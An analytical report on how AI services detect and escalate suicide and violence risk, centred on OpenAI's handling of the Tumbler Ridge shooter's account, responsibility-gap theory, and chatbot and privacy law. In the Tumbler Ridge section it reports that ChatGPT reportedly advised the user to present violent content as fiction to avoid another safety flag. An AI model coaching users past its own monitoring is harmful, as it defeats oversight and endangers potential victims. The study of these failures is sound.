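Facebook, which belongs to Meta, began using software to look for posts about suicide in 2017. The software scores the comments under a post as well as the post itself, because friends asking whether someone is all right can be a better sign of danger than the person's own words. It passes the most urgent cases to reviewers, some of whom have special training in suicide and self-harm. They can show the user sources of help or, if they think the danger is imminent, contact the emergency services. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, wrote in November 2018 that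 the company had helped first responders reach about 3,500 people in a year. He didn't report how many of them were in danger or how many wanted the visit. This account relies on the company's descriptions from 2017 and 2018, and Meta may have changed the system since.

Facebook's managers therefore accepted a risk that OpenAI's managers chose to avoid. Facebook reviewers could send help to people who had never agreed to it, and an unwanted visit could frighten or endanger them. OpenAI's rules prevent that harm, but they leave no way to reach an adult who hasn't named anyone. Facebook posts are also usually visible to other people, while a conversation with ChatGPT feels private, so users may reasonably expect different treatment.

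Other chatbot developers have made narrower arrangements. Anthropic announced in December 2025 that a classifier looks for signs of suicide risk in conversations with its chatbot, Claude, and displays a banner with crisis services. The announcement did not describe staff contacting anyone on the user's behalf. Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, ended open-ended chat for under-18s in November 2025. That reduces the number of young people whose crises the company could miss, but teenagers can lie about their age or move to another chatbot.

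### The Tumbler Ridge case

The best documented dispute over a company's escalation decision concerns a threat to other people, which raises different ethical questions from suicide risk. Sending police to a suicidal person overrides the wishes of the person the service is trying to protect. When a user threatens others, the possible victims haven't accepted any risk, so the user's wishes carry less weight. A company can therefore consistently set a lower threshold for reporting a possible attack than for reporting a possible suicide attempt.

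In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of a user in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, for conversations about gun violence. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that human reviewers then considered whether the account broke the company's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI closed the account but did not tell the police. About a dozen employees had reportedly debated the decision. The Wall Street Journal revealed that employees had considered alerting the authorities, according to the Canadian Press' *OpenAI safety reps summoned to Ottawa after B.C. shooting incident, minister says* (2026).

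On 10 February 2026 the user, by then 18, killed eight people. The victims were the user's mother and 11-year-old brother, at home, and five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school. The user then died by suicide.

After police named the attacker, OpenAI discovered that the same person had been using a second account. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) describes what Mother Jones reporter Mark Follman found when he reviewed large parts of both accounts. The user had told ChatGPT about the ban. ChatGPT reportedly explained why the software had flagged the earlier conversations and advised presenting violent content as fiction to avoid another flag. The accounts also contained images of self-harm, so a reviewer might have had reason to worry about the user as well as about other people.

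Follman asked OpenAI whether its systems had ever flagged the second account, and the company declined to answer. Either the systems didn't flag it, because the software failed or the user evaded it, or they did and someone made another decision that OpenAI has yet to explain.

### What "credible and imminent" means

O'Leary wrote in her letter that OpenAI did not contact the police because reviewers "did not identify credible and imminent planning". A threat is credible if the user seems to mean it and be able to carry it out, and imminent if the user seems likely to act very soon.

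The attack came eight months after the flag, so if the reviewers were asking whether the user would attack someone within days, they may have answered correctly. The threshold would then be at fault, rather than the people who applied it. Sean Fraser, Canada's justice minister, put more weight on how the company applied the threshold. He told The Logic, a Canadian news site, that there were problems with how OpenAI assessed credibility and imminence, and that a properly run process could prevent future tragedies.

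Imminence makes more sense as a test in a crisis service than in cases of planned attacks. A clinician who believes that someone will act tonight can justify breaking confidentiality because there is no time for gentler measures. With a planned attack, requiring imminence can rule out a report at the stage when it would be most useful, while the police still have time to make enquiries. However, a company that dropped the requirement would also report more of the many people who write angry or violent things with no date attached.

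The wording also varies. The letter refers to imminent "planning", while Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, quotes a standard of imminent and credible "risk" of serious physical harm to others. Risk is broader, because a user who describes violent fantasies for weeks may pose a risk without typing a plan. Two reviewers could disagree about such a user depending on which word they applied.

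### Who made the decision

Thirty lawsuits filed in September 2026 offer another explanation. According to NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), they allege that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team judged the account a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). The global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy, then allegedly overruled the investigators. One complaint attributes the decision to Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, or someone under him, with the approval of Sam Altman, the chief executive. It makes this claim "on information and belief", which means the plaintiff believes it but doesn't claim first-hand knowledge.

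Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told NPR it was "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the original decision or that the investigators report to Lehane. He also denied that politics or public relations played any part. Kwon said that the investigators and the legal department report to him, and that they set and apply the standards for police referrals.

The two sides may disagree less than it seems. The investigators could have thought the threat credible, as the lawsuits allege, while the company concluded that it wasn't imminent, as O'Leary's letter implies. Kwon's denial rules out one executive and one motive, but the remarks NPR quoted don't show who made the final decision or what the investigators recommended. If Kwon's account is right, he is the executive who can be expected to explain the decision.

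Managers are answerable under both accounts. If executives overruled trained investigators, they have to justify that decision, and if the investigators decided for themselves under the written threshold, the people who approved the threshold have to justify it. Whoever first opened the flagged conversation does not bear the main burden in either case.

People outside the company have struggled to get answers. Solomon summoned OpenAI's representatives to Ottawa in February. BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* reports that they discussed how the company identifies an imminent risk, but not the details of the case, which the police were still investigating. British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked for OpenAI's policies and records the same month. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that the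 company did not comply, that the commissioner ordered it to in September, and that OpenAI has asked a court to review the order. The commissioner is mainly investigating how ChatGPT used personal information in its replies, so the documents might not show who decided against a referral even if OpenAI hands them over.

### What OpenAI has changed

O'Leary promised in the letter that OpenAI would set up direct contacts with Canadian police, get better at detecting banned users who return and periodically reassess the thresholds its software uses for violence. It had already made its referral criteria more flexible, so that reviewers could report a user who hadn't mentioned a target, a means and a time. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria, the company would refer the account it banned in June 2025.

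That admission shows how much the decision depends on the written threshold, since the same conversations now lead to a different one. It is weaker evidence that the reviewers made a mistake at the time, because whoever reassessed the account in February 2026 knew what the user had gone on to do, which can make earlier warning signs look more obvious than they were.

The date of the change also matters, because if the new criteria were in force before February, OpenAI could have applied them to accounts it had already banned. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun refining its criteria with outside experts "several months ago", which suggests that the work started before the attack. Global News asked when the changes took effect and got no answer. A manager who loosens a threshold has to decide whether to reopen the cases that staff closed under the old one. Osman (2026), in *Ottawa demands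 OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*, reports that in March Solomon asked the company to review every message it had flagged in the past year and consider referring it to the RCMP.

In October, OpenAI announced further restrictions. ChatGPT would be able to end conversations in which a user keeps fixating on violence, and the company might temporarily suspend accounts after several such conversations. Ending a conversation stops the chatbot from helping with an attack, but it doesn't alert anyone who could intervene, and users can start again elsewhere, as the second account shows.

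### Would a report have prevented the attack?

A report in June 2025 could have saved lives only if the police had identified the user, taken the conversations seriously, found lawful grounds to act and done something that still made a difference eight months later. We don't know how likely that was. Closing the account did even less to prevent an attack, because the user opened another account and carried on.

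The argument for reporting is strongest when trained people have already reviewed a user's account and some of them want to call the police. At that point the company knows something that nobody else does. If it bans the user and tells no one, it also loses sight of someone it had reason to watch. A company should be willing to make many mistaken reports to avoid missing a mass shooting, because missing one is so much worse than sending police to question a harmless person.

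We now know what this user did, but the reviewers would also have seen similar-looking accounts whose owners never hurt anyone. To judge the decision fairly, we would need to know how many accounts like this one OpenAI banned in 2025 and what their owners did afterwards. A review like the one Solomon requested could supply the number of bans.

Besides police referral, OpenAI missed an opportunity when it didn't recognise the banned user's return. If it had, reviewers could have read months of further conversations and might have had stronger grounds for a report. That would have required better detection of banned users, but not a looser threshold for everyone else.

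### The cost to harmless users

Even a very accurate system would flag many harmless people, because attackers are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users are planning an attack. Software that found 90 of them and wrongly flagged one in 10,000 other users would flag about 80,000 harmless people. If reviewers dismissed 99 percent of those, they would still report about 800 harmless people to the police, along with at most 90 dangerous ones.

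Intent is also hard to judge. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford quoted in TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice*, warns that current technology can't reliably tell a novelist working out a murder from someone planning one. He argues that a company can recognise a credible threat only from patterns across several conversations. Looking for such patterns would probably reduce mistakes, but the company would have to examine more of what each user has written. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, adds that biased training data could lead the software to flag minority groups more often. The evidence on dialect in the section on automated flags gives this concern some support.

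Reporting could also discourage people from asking for help. Someone frightened by their own violent thoughts may want to discuss them, and someone with suicidal thoughts may assume that a company that reports threats to others also reports suicidal thoughts. Sophie Rottenberg told ChatGPT what she had hidden from her therapist, and people like her might say nothing if they expected the police to be called. The evidence for this is indirect, since the polls on fear of police involvement were about 988, not chatbots. OpenAI could reduce the problem by telling users during the conversation that it reports serious threats to other people but does not send the police for suicidal thoughts.

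Michael Geist, a Canadian law professor, argues for more transparency instead of more police reporting. The RCMP wouldn't have learned about the Tumbler Ridge account through transparency alone. But outsiders would be able to see how the company balances missed attacks against mistaken reports, which they can't do now.

The case for referring more of the accounts that worry reviewers is stronger than the case for lowering the software's threshold. Loosening the written test for referral adds reports only about the small group of users whose conversations trained staff have already read. Lowering the threshold exposes many more people to review, most of whom will be harmless.

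### The referral numbers

OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or more than two a day. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no total for any earlier quarter, no breakdown by country or type of threat, and no count of arrests. We therefore can't tell whether OpenAI refers more people now than before it changed its criteria.

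OpenAI publishes more exact figures on other matters. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child sexual abuse material in the first half of 2026, and 28 emergency requests from governments for user data. Neither figure includes threats that OpenAI chose to report to the police.

OpenAI claims that its referrals help disrupt violent plots, and links to two news stories as support. One is about a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other is about a farmer in Brazil whom the authorities accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI passed information about him to the FBI, which sent it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. After 54 days in custody, he was released on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His detention must have begun in June, so the original referral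 isn't one of the 200 from the third quarter.

The farmer's lawyer denies that the farmer is guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what he had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If that is true, the investigators couldn't see whether the chatbot had prompted or encouraged what he wrote. It isn't clear from the published facts whether the referral made a child safer or led an innocent man to lose 54 days of his life.

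OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027, but as Rijo notes, it hasn't committed to including referral counts by country or any other specific measure. The most useful addition would be what the police concluded about the people OpenAI reported, including how many they judged to be no threat.

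## How a decision can end up with no owner

Outsiders still don't know who decided not to report the Tumbler Ridge account, but OpenAI's own records may well show it. In other cases, a crisis service could search all its files after a death and still find nobody who decided to leave the person without help. Four accounts from philosophy and the social sciences help to explain how this can happen. Their main examples are governments, power stations, aircraft and learning machines, so they need some adjustment to fit a crisis service.

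### Too many contributors

A decision can end up with no owner even when no software is involved. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, pointed out that many officials contribute to government decisions in different ways, which makes it hard to hold any of them morally responsible for the result. He called this the problem of many hands. People usually respond by blaming whoever is at the top or the whole group, but Thompson argues that both responses distort what responsibility means. He would instead ask whether each official helped cause the result and acted voluntarily, and then decide which of their excuses are valid.

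Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, explains that an investigator can get further with this method by describing the failure narrowly. It may be impossible to find one person who caused all the damage from an oil spill, but quite possible to find who skipped a safety precaution on the well. Similarly, "Who is responsible for what happened to Rowan?" is harder to answer than "Why did her flagged post wait 45 minutes?" Thompson also limits the excuse of ignorance. If backlogs are common on thinly staffed nights, a manager should expect and plan for them, though she doesn't have to foresee that a particular moderator will miss a particular post.

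However, even when everyone receives a fair share of the blame, the shares may add up to much less than the harm. Three people who each made a small mistake have not done something as bad as letting a student die, either individually or together.

Thompson assumes that an investigator can find out what each person did, but this depends partly on how organisations write about their failures. He criticises the official report on the attacks of 11 September 2001 for phrases such as "information was not shared", which leave out who failed to share it. An incident review that concludes "the case was not escalated" similarly leaves out who failed to escalate it. Thompson's account fits crisis support best when a case is passed from one person or service to another, such as in the hours between Rowan's plan with the clinician and the opening of the university's counselling service.

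### A machine that nobody can predict

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) attributes the problem to the machine. He argues that people are responsible for an action only if they know the relevant facts and can choose freely between alternatives. The operator of an ordinary machine learns from the manual what to expect, and accepts responsibility by using the machine as instructed. If the machine departs from its specification, the manufacturer is responsible.

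A machine that keeps learning while in use disrupts this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office building and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Such a machine learns by trial and error, so some errors are unavoidable. Matthias concludes that society must either give up these machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept that traditional ideas of responsibility can't cover everything they do.

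This argument fits crisis software only in part. The detectors described earlier typically stay the same until somebody retrains or replaces them, so a service can test one before relying on it. The argument fits best when a vendor updates its model without telling the service, because the manager who set the threshold no longer knows how the detector behaves. But the vendor knows about the update and controls it, so responsibility has moved to the vendor rather than disappeared.

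Another of Matthias's examples, a system for diagnosing lung cancer in places without a senior pathologist, is closer to a risk flag. The researchers who built it made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms. Matthias argues that nobody can justly blame the programmer for a false alarm if the system's limits are known in advance. He also argues that statistics can't settle who is responsible, because knowing that 97 percent of lifts work almost perfectly does not guarantee that a given lift will.

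A manager who knows that her software misses one in ten people at risk is still accountable for choosing to accept that rate. She can explain why she did so and whether she considered anything better. But she cannot know which people the software will miss, so it would be unfair to blame her for missing Rowan in particular.

### Blaming the nearest person

Responsibility can also end up with the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes how people blame a human operator who had little control over an automated system. She compares the operator to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. By taking the blame, the operator protects the technology's reputation.

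One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought the system had too much water. The control room had no gauge that measured the relevant water level directly, and the reading they relied on instead was wrong. Managers had also ignored a recurring fault in the filters. Early headlines still blamed human error.

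Elish found a similar pattern in the 2009 Air France crash, which killed 228 people. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots who had spent most of their careers monitoring a computer suddenly had to fly. Under the certification rules, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so only the crew could officially have failed. By a similar standard, a flagging tool has done its job once a flag enters the queue, even if the only moderator on shift has 50 others to read.

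The idea assumes that people can be blamed for outcomes they don't control, and it applies to the moderator or clinician who opened the message. The log shows when she read it and what she did next, but the case file probably doesn't mention the meeting where the night shift was cut. A service under pressure to explain a death may look only at the log.

This doesn't always happen. Elish contrasts her cases with the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. By the time the public heard about it, months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer, and newspapers blamed the computer. In the Tumbler Ridge case, too, the lawsuits accuse OpenAI's executives, not the reviewers who read the flagged account. Elish studied public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, not legal liability. She also tries to explain only who tends to fill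 gaps in responsibility, not why the gaps arise.

### Several gaps instead of one

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) argues that people use the phrase "responsibility gap" for at least four different problems. Matthias described a gap in culpability, where something goes wrong and everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. A gap in moral accountability exists when people can't explain their actions to one another. For example, if software holds back Rowan's post and she asks why, the moderator may only be able to tell her that the score was high.

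A gap in public accountability means that citizens can't get an adequate explanation from a public body. This can happen when discretion moves from frontline staff to the programmers and analysts who design a system, especially if they work for a private company that won't disclose how it works. A National Health Service forum that buys its detector from a vendor could have this problem. A commercial chatbot company is a less obvious case because it holds no public office.

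The last gap is in active responsibility, the duty to prevent harm. Some people don't realise they have this duty, and others know but lack the ability or motivation to carry it out. A data scientist who picks the cut-off with the best test score may not realise she is deciding whose messages nobody will read. This gap can exist for months before anyone is harmed, so it is the most useful of the four for a service that wants to find its weak points early.

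Santoni de Sio and Mecacci assume that each kind of responsibility matters for its own reasons, so closing one responsibility gap may leave others open. They also accept that bureaucracies can produce gaps even without machine learning. Their account therefore covers more of crisis support than the other three do, but it is so broad that almost any badly run organisation would have a gap of some kind.

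They also discuss a more precise test, called tracing. For every important action of a system, at least one person should understand what the system can and can't do, know that they may have to answer for the action, and be able to do so. Rowan's forum might fail this test for posts that score below the threshold. The developer understands the software's weaknesses but doesn't run the forum, and the manager who does may never have seen a test of how often the software misses people.

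### Who knew, who could act and who had to

These accounts draw on three conditions that people usually apply when they hold someone responsible. The person knew or should have known the relevant facts, had enough control to act differently, and had a duty to act that came from a job, a contract or the law. Failing to escalate is an omission, so the duty is needed to distinguish the few people who had taken on the task of helping Rowan from everyone else who didn't help that night.

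The table applies the conditions to a forum like Rowan's, where moderators mainly read flagged posts and escalate a case by referring it to the duty clinician. The duties listed are those someone could reasonably expect of each role, and they are not always legal duties.

| | Never flagged | Flagged but not read | Read but not escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Knows the average miss rate but not this case. Controls the model. Has a duty to disclose its known weaknesses. | Doesn't know about the case. Has some control if false alarms from the tool caused the backlog, and then a duty to reduce them. | Doesn't know about the case. Has some control if a misleading score influenced the moderator, and then a duty to correct it. |
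| Moderator | Doesn't know about the case. Has a duty only if the job includes reading unflagged posts. | Knows that flags are waiting and chooses which to open, but can't add staff. Has a duty to report a backlog. | Has read the post, can refer it and has a duty to do so if it meets the criteria. |
| Duty clinician | Doesn't know about the case and has no duty to look for it. | The same, unless she also supervises the queue. | Doesn't know about the case, because the moderator didn't refer it. |
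| Manager | Knows that the threshold leaves some people unread. Controls it and has a duty to check what it misses. | Should know about backlogs. Controls staffing, within a budget, and has a duty to plan for busy nights. | Doesn't know about the case. Controls training and the criteria for referral, and has a duty to supervise. |
| Commissioner | Knows only what the provider reports. Can demand tests for missed cases and has a duty to ask. | Can pay for more staff, and has a duty to respond if it learns of the backlog. | Doesn't know about the case. Controls which local services it offers, and has a duty to keep their contact details correct. |

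In the table, someone meets all three conditions for that particular user only when a moderator has read the post. The clinician would also meet them if the moderator had referred the case to her and she had taken it no further. The manager meets all three for the arrangements in every column, but usually not for the individual user. She would owe Rowan's family an answer if they asked why so few people were on shift, but she could explain why nobody helped Rowan only by describing what other people did.

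The table also implies that a moderator who opens a post and misjudges it is easier to blame than one who never gets to it, at least if the queue was long enough to explain the delay. A service that reviews only the cases its staff have read makes this problem worse, because it never examines the flags that nobody opened.

### Four reasonable steps and a poor result

Even if everyone does their part reasonably well, the service as a whole may do badly. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 people at risk write to a service. The software detects 90 percent of them. Moderators read 80 percent of the detected cases in time and escalate 85 percent of those they read. Finally, the clinician or an outside service reaches 70 percent of the people whose cases were escalated. If the steps are independent, the share of people who get help is

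0.9 × 0.8 × 0.85 × 0.7 = 0.4284

or about 43 percent.

| Step | Success rate | People remaining | People lost at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected | 90% | 900 | 100 |
| Read in time | 80% | 720 | 180 |
| Escalated | 85% | 612 | 108 |
| Reached | 70% | 428 | 184 |

Of the 1,000 people, 572 get no help through this route, even though none of these rates on its own suggests negligence. Reaching 70 percent of people may even be good for a forum that has only their email addresses.

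An investigator with perfect records could identify the step at which each of the 572 was lost, but might not find anyone there at fault. A moderator who escalates 85 of every 100 serious cases misses 15, and an equally careful colleague might miss just as many. If asked who failed, the developer can defend the 90 percent and the moderators the 85 percent, but nobody has to answer for the overall result of 43 percent unless a manager has taken responsibility for it. Even that manager may not know the figure, since services rarely learn whom their software missed or what happened after a handover.

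Perfecting a single step would not fix the result either. Flawless detection would raise the overall success rate only to about 48 percent. Reaching every person whose case was escalated would raise it to 61 percent, the most that any single improvement could achieve. For an overall rate of 90 percent, each of the four steps would have to succeed about 97.4 percent of the time.

Treating the steps as independent is a simplification, because it assumes that success at one step is unrelated to success at another. Someone who states a plan outright is probably easier for software to detect and for a moderator to judge. Someone who writes at three in the morning may meet an understaffed queue and a closed clinic. When the same people are hard to help at every step, the failures overlap and the service misses fewer people overall. If each rate applied separately to all 1,000 people and the failures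 overlapped completely, the overall rate would be 70 percent, the rate of the weakest step. If they overlapped as little as possible, it would be 25 percent, because each step would miss different people (100 + 200 + 150 + 300 = 750).

Even if overlap raises the overall rate, the service works well for people who write plainly during the day and badly for those who write obliquely at night. The model leaves out other ways of getting help. A member may report a post that the software missed, and some people will call a friend or a helpline. The 43 percent is therefore not an estimate for any real service, but it shows why reviewing each person's work can miss a failure of the whole system.

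### The organisation as owner

One objection is that the decision does have an owner. The company that runs the forum chose the software, wrote the rules and hired the staff, so the company is responsible. Thompson acknowledges two claimed advantages of this view. It avoids blaming individuals unfairly, and it holds responsible the party best able to pay compensation and make reforms. The view can also account for the chain calculation, because the 43 percent is the company's result even if it isn't any one employee's.

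The same approach could cover the software. The philosopher Christian List draws a parallel between AI systems and group agents, such as companies. He suggests that regulators should permit autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems can function as moral agents or there is an arrangement to transfer liability. A comment on his proposal, *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, counters that such an arrangement can fill a gap in responsibility only if we already have good reasons to hold groups responsible. We probably have such reasons for crisis services, since few people would accept a provider's claim that it was not responsible for its own software or staff.

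The usual reply is that corporate responsibility settles who pays damages, but not who must act tonight. An employee has to read Rowan's post at 11.55, and if each employee believes that someone else is dealing with it, the post will go unread even if the company is liable. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that liability generally requires provable harm. A service could leave flags unread for a year and never have to pay if nobody could connect a death to the delay. Thompson's concern is that holding only the organisation responsible is unfair, because its members are then either all equally to blame or all excused, whatever each of them did.

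However, a company can be responsible for more than the reply implies. A commissioner can require a provider to read every flag within an hour and can end the contract if it doesn't. The provider then has to explain its failures even if nobody was harmed, so it has a strong reason to decide who reads the flags. If it never decides, the company is plainly accountable for that management failure. Demanding a named individual can also do harm. A service could name the moderator as the "owner" of every flag without giving him more time or authority, which would create the crumple zone that Elish warns about.

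The objection is weaker when several organisations share the work. For example, a vendor may supply the software, a company run the forum, a university pay for it and a local clinic take over in the morning. "The organisation" could then mean any of the four, so Thompson's problem applies to organisations as well as officials. Appleton found that it was unclear whether a digital provider, its commissioner or both would be liable, which suggests that this confusion arises in practice.

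The objection is right that somebody can nearly always be held accountable afterwards, at least when one organisation runs the whole service. But a company can be fully responsible for a post that none of its staff has the job of reading. The person who wrote it can be left waiting for a reply, whether we call this a responsibility gap or bad management.

### Human oversight as a false reassurance

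Many services and regulators try to avoid these problems by having a person check what the software does. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that this can make matters worse. He surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world that call for human oversight, including laws, proposed laws and official guidance. By human oversight he means a person's judgment at the moment an algorithm makes a particular prediction or decision. For instance, Washington State allows its agencies to use facial recognition in some high-impact decisions only if there is "meaningful human review".

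Green finds two flaws in these policies. First, most research suggests that people can't reliably do the checking the policies require. Second, as a result, the policies allow governments to use unreliable algorithms without fixing them. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to catch the error. Green adds to Elish's account by explaining how a written policy can put someone in the crumple zone in advance.

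Green's evidence on human performance may not carry over fully to crisis services. He writes about settings such as courts, where a judge may have to decide whether to accept an algorithm's prediction about a defendant. A moderator can check a flag against the message itself, and the ReachOut trial gave no sign that moderators neglected unflagged messages in general. A human check probably does catch false alarms. Without one, software could alert a relative or contact the police because someone had quoted a song lyric.

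His argument is much stronger for missed cases. A promise that trained staff review every flag covers only the people the software flags. In the example above, it would do nothing for the 100 people the software missed. It would also do little for the 180 whose flags nobody read in time, unless the service had enough staff to keep the promise. A commissioner who hears that "a human makes the final decision" could easily overlook both groups and approve a detector she would otherwise have questioned.

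Defenders of these tools can answer that a flawed flag may still be better than none. If Crisis Text Line had rejected its software because it missed some high-risk texters, those it did identify would probably have waited longer. Green wants agencies to produce evidence that human oversight works before they rely on it, but he doesn't propose abandoning oversight or algorithms. A crisis service could gather part of that evidence from the practice shifts suggested earlier, which remove the flags from some serious posts.

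## What the law requires, and of whom

Unlike a commissioner, a court usually can't act on unread flags alone. Before it awards damages, it must find that the defendant breached a duty and that the breach caused harm. Those duties come from recent chatbot statutes, European rules on automated decisions and the much older law of negligence. Legislators and judges wrote few of them with crisis services in mind, and they don't all bind the same person.

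### The company that operates a chatbot

California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, covers companion chatbots, meaning systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. It excludes customer service bots and most video game characters. The definition depends on what a system can do, so a general assistant such as ChatGPT may well be covered even though OpenAI doesn't sell it as a companion.

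The company that offers the chatbot has three duties concerning suicide:

- **Protocol**: it must maintain and publish a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol has to include a notice that refers users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service.
- **Measurement**: it must use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal ideation.
- **Reporting**: from 1 July 2027, it must tell California's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many of these notices it issued and what protocols it has. The report can't contain personal information, and the office will publish the data.

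Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction and for their actual loss or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

An automatic message with a helpline number satisfies the referral duty. The statute doesn't require a person to read the conversation, or the company to alert a relative. The annual count of notices will be hard to interpret, because a high count may reflect many users in distress or just a low threshold, and it leaves out everyone the software missed. The statute doesn't define "evidence-based". Since tools that spot serious posts can still grade them badly, two companies could use defensible methods and publish figures that aren't comparable.

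New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user to a crisis service. The state's attorney general enforces it, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day. In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed draft rules that are much more demanding. If a user stated an intention to die by suicide, a person would have to take over the conversation and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. To comply, a company would need trained staff on duty at all hours.

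Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 requires forums and social platforms to reduce the risk that users see illegal content, such as encouragement to suicide, and to protect children from content that promotes suicide. Ofcom, the regulator, also expects services to name a person accountable for compliance. But these duties mainly protect readers, so a forum could meet them by quickly hiding a dangerous post without ever contacting its author.

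The United States has no federal law that specifically requires chatbot companies to test for harm to children, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026). The advocacy group wants Congress to impose a duty of care that would require companies to prevent foreseeable harm to minors and publish safety test results. Its example is Character.AI, which filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 after families alleged that its chatbots had contributed to teenagers' suicides. People who win damages from a bankrupt company may collect little, which is a good reason not to rely on lawsuits alone.

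None of the American or British laws above requires a company to tell the police that a user has threatened someone. Privacy law usually permits such a report in an emergency. Under the American Stored Communications Act, a provider may give the authorities a customer's messages if it believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay. Canada's federal privacy law has a similar exception for emergencies that threaten someone's life, health or security. A plan with no date fits these exceptions less easily, which may be one reason companies use imminence as a test.

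After the Tumbler Ridge attack, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, left open the possibility of going further, saying in April that "all options are on the table" once the country's AI Safety Institute had assessed OpenAI's protocols, according to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooting victims' families suing ChatGPT parent company in California* (2026). Any law that made reporting compulsory would have to define the threshold for a report, which companies now set themselves.

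### Whoever lets a score decide

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The rule binds the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, which for a peer forum is normally the company running it rather than its moderators.

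An organisation can make such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the decision uses health data, as one based on a suicide-risk score almost certainly does, the organisation needs either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest, along with suitable safeguards. The GDPR allows an organisation to use health data to save the life of someone who can't consent, but under Article 22 that isn't a ground for leaving the decision to software.

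In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to grant a loan. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a score for a woman whose loan application a lender then refused. The agency argued that the lender had made the decision. Had the Court agreed, the applicant would have had little protection, since the lender couldn't explain the score and the agency, which could, would have had no duty to do so under this rule. A crisis support service might make a similar argument, that its software only produces a score and a person makes the decision.

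Whether a crisis flag meets the same test depends on what happens after it is raised. A flag that only displays a helpline number probably doesn't affect anyone significantly enough. If a moderator reads the flag and may dismiss it, a person makes the decision, unless the moderator approves nearly everything the software suggests.

It is harder to say whether the SCHUFA ruling covers low scores. If moderators read only flagged posts, the score alone determines which posts they never read, so the forum relies on it at least as much as the lender relied on SCHUFA's score. However, the forum could argue that it made no decision about the people who wrote the unread posts, because they got the same service as other members and had no right to a moderator's attention. That argument is much weaker for a text line that can't answer everyone and leaves the lowest-ranked texters without a reply. A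 court could plausibly find that such a ranking affects people as seriously as a refused loan, but that would extend a ruling about credit to a very different service.

If Article 22 applied under the contract or consent exception, the texter could ask for a person to intervene and could contest the decision. These rights would be of little use to someone in crisis who didn't know that software had put her at the back of the queue. In practice, the article would affect managers more, because they would have to justify the ranking before they used it.

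Since February 2026, UK law has defined a decision as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement", and it has kept the tightest restrictions for decisions that use sensitive data such as health information. If a moderator clicks through flags without reading them, that would probably not count as meaningful involvement.

### The maker and the user of a high-risk system

The EU AI Act's main human oversight duties apply only when an AI system has a use that the Act classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, the system's provider, usually its developer, must design it so that people can understand its limits, notice when they are relying on it too much, and override or stop it. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

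"Support" is the most useful word here for a moderator working alone. A service that left him with 50 unread flags and no one to call could hardly claim to have supported him. The duty falls on the organisation, which couldn't meet it just by naming him as the overseer.

The high-risk list includes software that evaluates and classifies emergency calls, software that dispatches emergency services or sets their priorities, and systems that triage patients in emergency healthcare. The wording clearly covers some kinds of crisis software, but it is doubtful whether it covers others.

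| What the software does | High-risk? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks emergency calls or decides which ambulance goes first | Yes | The list names this use |
| Sorts texters at a crisis line by risk | Uncertain | It resembles patient triage, but the line may not provide emergency healthcare |
| Flags forum posts for a moderator | Probably not | The moderator decides on a reply, not on sending emergency services |
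| Flags chatbot conversations for a review team | Probably not | The team can ask for help but doesn't dispatch it |
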